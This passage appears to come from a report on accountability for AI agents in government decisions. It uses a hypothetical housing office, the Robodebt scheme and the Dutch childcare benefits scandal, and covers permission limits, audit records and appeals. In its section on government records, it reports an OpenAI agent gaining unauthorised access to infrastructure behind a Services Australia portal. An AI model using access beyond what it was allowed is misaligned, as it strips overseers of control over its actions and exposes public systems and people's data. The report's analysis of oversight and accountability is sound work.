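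A record for rare actions takes much longer to build. If the office refuses emergency housing 20 times a week, it would need nearly three years to collect 3,000 refusals, and by then it would almost certainly have replaced the model. A good record also changes only one of the five factors, and a wrong refusal after 3,000 correct ones would still leave someone homeless.

### Narrowing it again

Evidence about an agent applies only to the conditions in which the office collected it. The Canadian guide tells departments to reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data, permissions, scope or legal framework change. The housing office should go further and reduce the agent's permission automatically, then restore it after new tests. Five events should trigger this:

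- A new model may fail on cases that the old one handled well. The office should stop the supplier from changing models without notice and run the new one on closed cases first.
- A new law or policy can turn a correct action into a mistake overnight.
- A new population may have different circumstances. An agent tested on single adults has no record with families who have just arrived from abroad.
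- A new tool widens what the agent can do, and may trigger side effects in other systems.
- A rise in complaints, corrections or successful appeals may reveal a fault that the samples missed.

Complaints are the least reliable of these signals, because people who don't speak the language or fear losing their home may not complain. A fall in complaints can even mean that an agent has made the office harder to reach.

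Some changes have no obvious date, such as when applications slowly become more complicated or staff start treating an agent's ranking as the decision. The Canadian guide therefore suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand for comparison. If their answers start to differ from the agent's, the office should find out whether the experts' answers or the agent's have changed.

Narrowing the agents' permission to act without individual approval takes staff time, which the office must plan for. If a new model means that another 1,000 cases a week go back for approval, they will take 167 hours, more than all the time the ten officials had for sampling. An office without spare reviewers would do better to postpone the new model than to give in to the temptation to run it under the old, wider permission.

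### Counting the time to a correct outcome

Under its strategy, the UAE aims to at least halve the time government operations take and to improve the accuracy of their output by 90%. Speed is much easier to measure than accuracy, and an office can look fast by making quick decisions that others have to correct.

Suppose a housing office used to take five days to decide each application and got 4% wrong. Each mistake took another 60 days to correct, so the average time to a correct outcome was 5 + 0.04 × 60, or 7.4 days. With an agent, the office decides in one day but gets 12% wrong. Its first decisions are 80% faster, but the average time to a correct outcome rises to 8.2 days. On these figures, the agent saves time only if its error rate stays below about 10.7%.

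The calculation should include the hours that applicants, advisers and tribunals spend on corrections, since an agent can save the office time by creating more work for them. It should also include people who never appeal. The correction figures omit them, so an agent that discourages appeals will seem to have improved the average. The random sample is the best way to find these people, because officials open those files whether or not anyone complained.

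## Who is accountable for a decision that an agent prepared and an official approved?

When an office takes 60 days to correct a mistake, somebody still has to answer for those 60 days. Being accountable can mean four things:

- **giving reasons** to the person affected
- **correcting** the decision
- **compensating** the person for the harm
- **facing consequences**, such as discipline, dismissal or defeat at an election

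One person can rarely do all four. An official can explain a refusal but has no budget for compensation, while a minister can resign without learning why a particular applicant went without a room. An AI agent can draft an explanation, but it cannot pay compensation or be dismissed.

### The housing case after a wrongful refusal

Suppose the housing agent notices the aunt's flat this time and recommends refusing the 17-year-old because a relative has a spare room. The official reads the summary for three minutes and approves the refusal, so the applicant spends the weekend in a bus station. The flat wasn't a safe place to go, because when the applicant stayed there in the spring, the aunt told the parents where their child was.

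Ten days earlier, the supplier had replaced the agent's model with one that treats any relative's spare room as suitable. The technical team had not rerun its tests on closed cases. The service manager expected officials to clear 40 files a day, and the head of the office had refused to pay for a second reviewer.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. The refusal looks like a void if the office asks only who left a teenager in a bus station, but responsibility looks fragmented once somebody asks who started using the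 new model without testing it.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends asking this more specific kind of question. He also argues that ignorance is only a limited excuse, because competent officials should anticipate common kinds of fault. The head of the office could not have known about the aunt, but could have foreseen that officials with three minutes per file would miss something important.

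In practice, a person who complains about the decision will probably start with the official whose name is on the letter. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but here the operator protects the system by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage emphasised human error more than the design of the control room or the managers' decision to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

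The operators made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, and the housing official approved the refusal. The official holds the legal power to decide and should have to give reasons for using it. But whether the official is disciplined should depend on what they could reasonably have noticed. To find out, the office could give ten other officials the same screen and the same three minutes, without telling them what happened. If eight also approve the refusal, punishing the first official will do little to prevent the next mistake.

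### Who should answer for what

An office can reduce the problem of many hands by allocating duties before anything goes wrong:

| Who | What they answer for | Question after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Minister, councillors or agency head | The policy, its legal basis, the decision to use an agent, and enough money for reviewers | Why did one official have to review 40 files a day? |
| The agent's owner (the manager who runs the service) | Which actions need approval, how long officials have, and when to suspend the agent | Who allowed the new model to start work? |
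| Authorising official | The decision about this applicant | Did the official open the records, and was there time to? |
| Technical team | Testing, permissions, the approval screen and the record | Why did nobody rerun the closed cases? |
| Supplier | Faults in the product, notice of changes, and help with investigations | Did the supplier tell the office about the new model? |

Each person who is assigned a duty needs the power to carry it out. For example, a manager should not be held accountable for leaving the agent on if they cannot switch it off.

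Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or monitoring, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly how to trade one value against another. If the new model misapplied the housing rules, the error was administrative. If the council's rules count every relative's spare room as suitable housing, the agent applied them correctly and the councillors should answer for the result.

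The applicant should not have to work out which of these people was at fault. The office should correct the decision and pay any compensation, then recover the money from the supplier if the contract allows it. This becomes harder when several organisations' agents deal with each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If the hostel's agent cancels a room that the office's agent booked, the office can't inspect or suspend the hostel's agent unless the two organisations have agreed to this beforehand.

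### Is one named person enough?

Australia's 2026 addendum on agents requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from AI agents. The Australian Government suggests that this accountability cover decisions an agent makes by itself over several steps, and that agencies define who is accountable for data from outside systems. But the requirement doesn't specify how senior the accountable person must be, what powers they need, or which of the four kinds of accountability they owe. An agency could therefore appear to comply by naming the authorising official in every case, which would create a moral crumple zone.

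A single name gives the applicant somebody to ring, but it is not enough inside the office. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that an organisation could in principle make many, if not all, of the "many hands" accountable, and the table above applies this to the housing office.

Naming only the person at the top has a different weakness. Thompson observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often ends there. Blaming only the organisation doesn't solve this, because it treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. He proposes appointing specific people to watch for faults in how an organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the failure.

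### Robodebt: an authorisation with the main fact missing

Australia's Robodebt scheme had people with clear authority at every level, but it still raised unlawful debts for years. The Department of Human Services, which made welfare payments, compared recipients' reported income with tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only totals for longer periods, so the department often divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

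Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half. That income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment, although they reported their income correctly.

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 internal analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had also advised that debts calculated this way might not comply with the law.

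Neither warning reached the whole Cabinet. The March 2015 proposal to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging, and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The royal commission found that ministers who did not know the proposal's history were likely to be misled. Cabinet had the authority to approve the scheme but was in much the same position as a housing official whose summary leaves out the aunt. In Cabinet's case, though, people removed the missing fact, and the commission concluded that one senior official had deliberately tried to mislead Cabinet.

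Automation made the process faster and more rigid. The data-matching covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, according to an extract from the commission's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia. The software could not depart from its fixed rules, as the commission noted in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

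During the scheme, staff answered recipients' calls and handled complaints, and after some recipients died by suicide, the department sometimes reviewed the particular case. But it did not use these cases to examine the method behind the debts. When the department's acting head asked for legal advice in January 2017, the department had none on averaging as the scheme used it. The commission found that the permanent head then told staff to stop preparing the advice.

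### Why complaints did not stop Robodebt

On 8 March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. A minister later told Parliament that tribunals had reached similar conclusions in 424 cases (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The Canberra Times reported from the commission's findings that the department kept the rulings out of view by accepting defeat in each case, since an appeal would have made them public.

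Outside scrutiny also failed. Officials initially withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, and later gave a false account of how they had handled that advice. The head of the Department of Social Services assured the Ombudsman, without checking, that the scheme complied with the law. Ministers and departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice on averaging, but nobody finalised it, and the government was still issuing debts more than a year later.

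When a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it within days and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. It responded to a second challenge in much the same way, but in November 2019 the government conceded that case and stopped relying on averaging alone.

Correction and compensation came late for recipients. The government refunded debts, and the Federal Court approved a settlement fund of A$112 million, including legal costs (BTW Media). In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The commission referred individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter, which became public only after three years, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet.

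Robodebt only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The commission blamed ministers and senior officials more than the staff who answered the phones. Earlier, however, the government had defended the scheme partly by singling out recipients who complained in the media. The scheme's victims were therefore blamed first, though they had even less control over it than the staff.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

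In the Netherlands, parents paid for childcare and claimed part of the cost from the tax authority. If proof was missing for even a small part of their own share, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros over a missing receipt. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also the parliament that passed the law and the judges who upheld its harsh application.

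The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials would check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials who reviewed the selected applications received no explanation of the risk score. Without one, they could check a parent's receipts but could not judge whether the tax authority had a fair reason to ask for them.

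Parents complained for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. But until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment, so a parent could have an individual hearing and still lose under the same unfair rule.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister also led the next one, which supports Thompson's doubts about resignation as a form of accountability. The search for causes did continue, and a second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024. The government also promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, without requiring them to prove every loss first.

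| Source of harm | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pressure to save money | Pressure to stop fraud |
| Law | Debts without proof of fortnightly income | Full repayment for small mistakes |
| Data | Income averaged over long periods | Nationality as a sign of risk |
| Management | Legal warnings hidden or ignored | Parents treated as fraudsters and denied payment plans |
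| Automation | Rigid rules applied to a very large group | A model that chose whom officials checked |

An authorising official at the end of either process could have corrected some cases, but only people with power over the items in the first four rows could have stopped the harm. An office that assigns accountability only for its agent would therefore leave out most of what went wrong.

### A record that lets an auditor reconstruct the case

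An auditor who investigates the housing refusal a year later needs to know what happened on that Friday, even if the office has since changed the agent, the rules and the applicant's file:

| What to record | Entry for the wrongful refusal |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model, its instructions and the housing rules in force that day |
| Sources | Every search and every document the agent opened, as it stood at the time |
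| Proposal | The exact recommendation and the full text of the refusal letter |
| What the official saw | A copy of the screen, including which links the official opened |
| Changes | Any edit by the official, with the earlier version |
| Reasons | The official's own reasons, separate from the agent's |
| Action | What the systems did, including the time and address of the letter |
| Outcome | Complaints, appeals, corrections and what later happened to the applicant |

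The office should test its record of decisions by asking someone who had no part in the work to use it to reconstruct 20 randomly chosen cases. Running the agent again can't replace the record, because the same model can give a different answer to the same file.

Even a perfect log of this kind would have missed the decisions that caused Robodebt, which people made in meetings and emails. Direct evidence was so scarce that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other documents. The housing office should therefore also record who approved the new model, who set the target of 40 files, and what legal advice they had. The Royal Commission recommended standards for documenting important decisions, and it wanted departments to finalise draft legal advice or record why they had not, so that they could not shelve an inconvenient draft without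 explanation.

### Why the government needs its own copy

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. According to McMullen in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, the agency learned of this only in September, when OpenAI told it. McMullen proposes an audit trail that governments can verify without the supplier. She has an interest in this remedy because she runs a company that sells controls for agents, but the incident supports her argument. A supplier that holds the only record can delete it, go out of business, or decide what investigators see. Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant writing in the Mail & Guardian, argues that no contract should stop auditors or courts from reconstructing what an agent did.

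Keeping a copy of the screen the official saw increases the risk to the applicant's privacy. The screen may show a youth worker's note about violence at home, and a second copy gives hackers and curious staff another place to find it. An office that handles 10,000 cases a week would store more than half a million copies a year.

The office can reduce the risk by storing a reference to the exact version of each document, along with a hash that would reveal any change. This works only if the original system keeps old versions, because a hash can't restore a deleted note. If an old version might be lost, the office needs a protected copy that few people can open, with a log of who opened it.

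The office should keep the record for as long as it can act against the applicant. Robodebt covered payments from several years earlier, which made it hard for recipients to find old payslips. If the office can demand repayment for six years, it should keep the evidence for the original payment for those six years, then delete it unless a dispute is still open.

### Notice, reasons and a different decision-maker

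The record helps the applicant only if they know there is something to challenge. A letter that says "You do not meet the criteria" gives them nothing to answer. A better letter would give the reason, such as "We refused because you stayed with your aunt in the spring and we believe you can stay there again," so that the applicant could reply that the aunt told the parents.

The letter should also explain that an AI agent prepared the recommendation, name the official who made the decision, and state how to appeal. The office has to send it somewhere the parents won't see it. The office should accept appeals by phone and in person, so that someone who cannot use the website can still appeal.

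Someone who did not approve the refusal should decide the appeal. Appointing a different person is not enough if they read the same summary and have the same three minutes. The reviewer should start with the applicant's account and the original records, form a view before looking at the agent's recommendation, and have the power to book a room immediately. The reviewer should also report to a different manager, because someone who depends on the head of the service may hesitate to find fault with it.

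The Robodebt commission recommended that Services Australia not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it to. The equivalent for the housing office is to provide the applicant with a room until the appeal is over. Otherwise, an applicant who was wrongly refused goes without a room while the office reviews its decision.

### From one appeal to everyone affected

Very few people appeal. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only about 0.05% of the unlawful debts. At that rate, an error affecting 2,000 households leads to one appeal on average, and an error affecting 180 has about a 9% chance of leading to even one. Housing applicants may appeal more often, but the office still can't wait for many complaints.

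The office should therefore consider why appeals succeed as well as how many succeed. If a tribunal finds a rule unlawful, that one ruling should be enough to suspend every action based on it. For a mistake of fact, the office could suspend the agent's work on similar cases after two successful appeals with the same cause. It must also count cases that it settles or quietly corrects. Otherwise it could avoid a suspension by conceding each complaint, as the Australian government tried to do in court.

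Suppose a second applicant also wins an appeal because the agent treated an unsafe relative's flat as suitable. The agent's owner stops it from recommending refusals on this ground, and officials take over those cases. The technical team then searches the record for every refusal since the new model came into use that mentions a relative's accommodation, and finds 180. At half an hour each, reopening them will take officials 90 hours. Officials should start with applicants who may have nowhere to sleep, and contact all 180 without waiting for them to appeal.

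The search will miss refusals for which the agent gave a different reason, so officials should also read a random sample of the new model's other refusals, and reopen the rest if they find the same fault. They should ask the supplier whether other offices use the model, because applicants in another city may have the same problem.

Somebody other than the agent's owner also needs the power to suspend it, since the owner may have a target to meet. This job would suit one of Thompson's overseers. The Robodebt commission recommended an outside body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a system for publishing important tribunal rulings. In its response, the Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations at least in principle. Publication would let an applicant's adviser see that a tribunal had already rejected the reason in the refusal letter, even if the housing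 office had decided to ignore the ruling.
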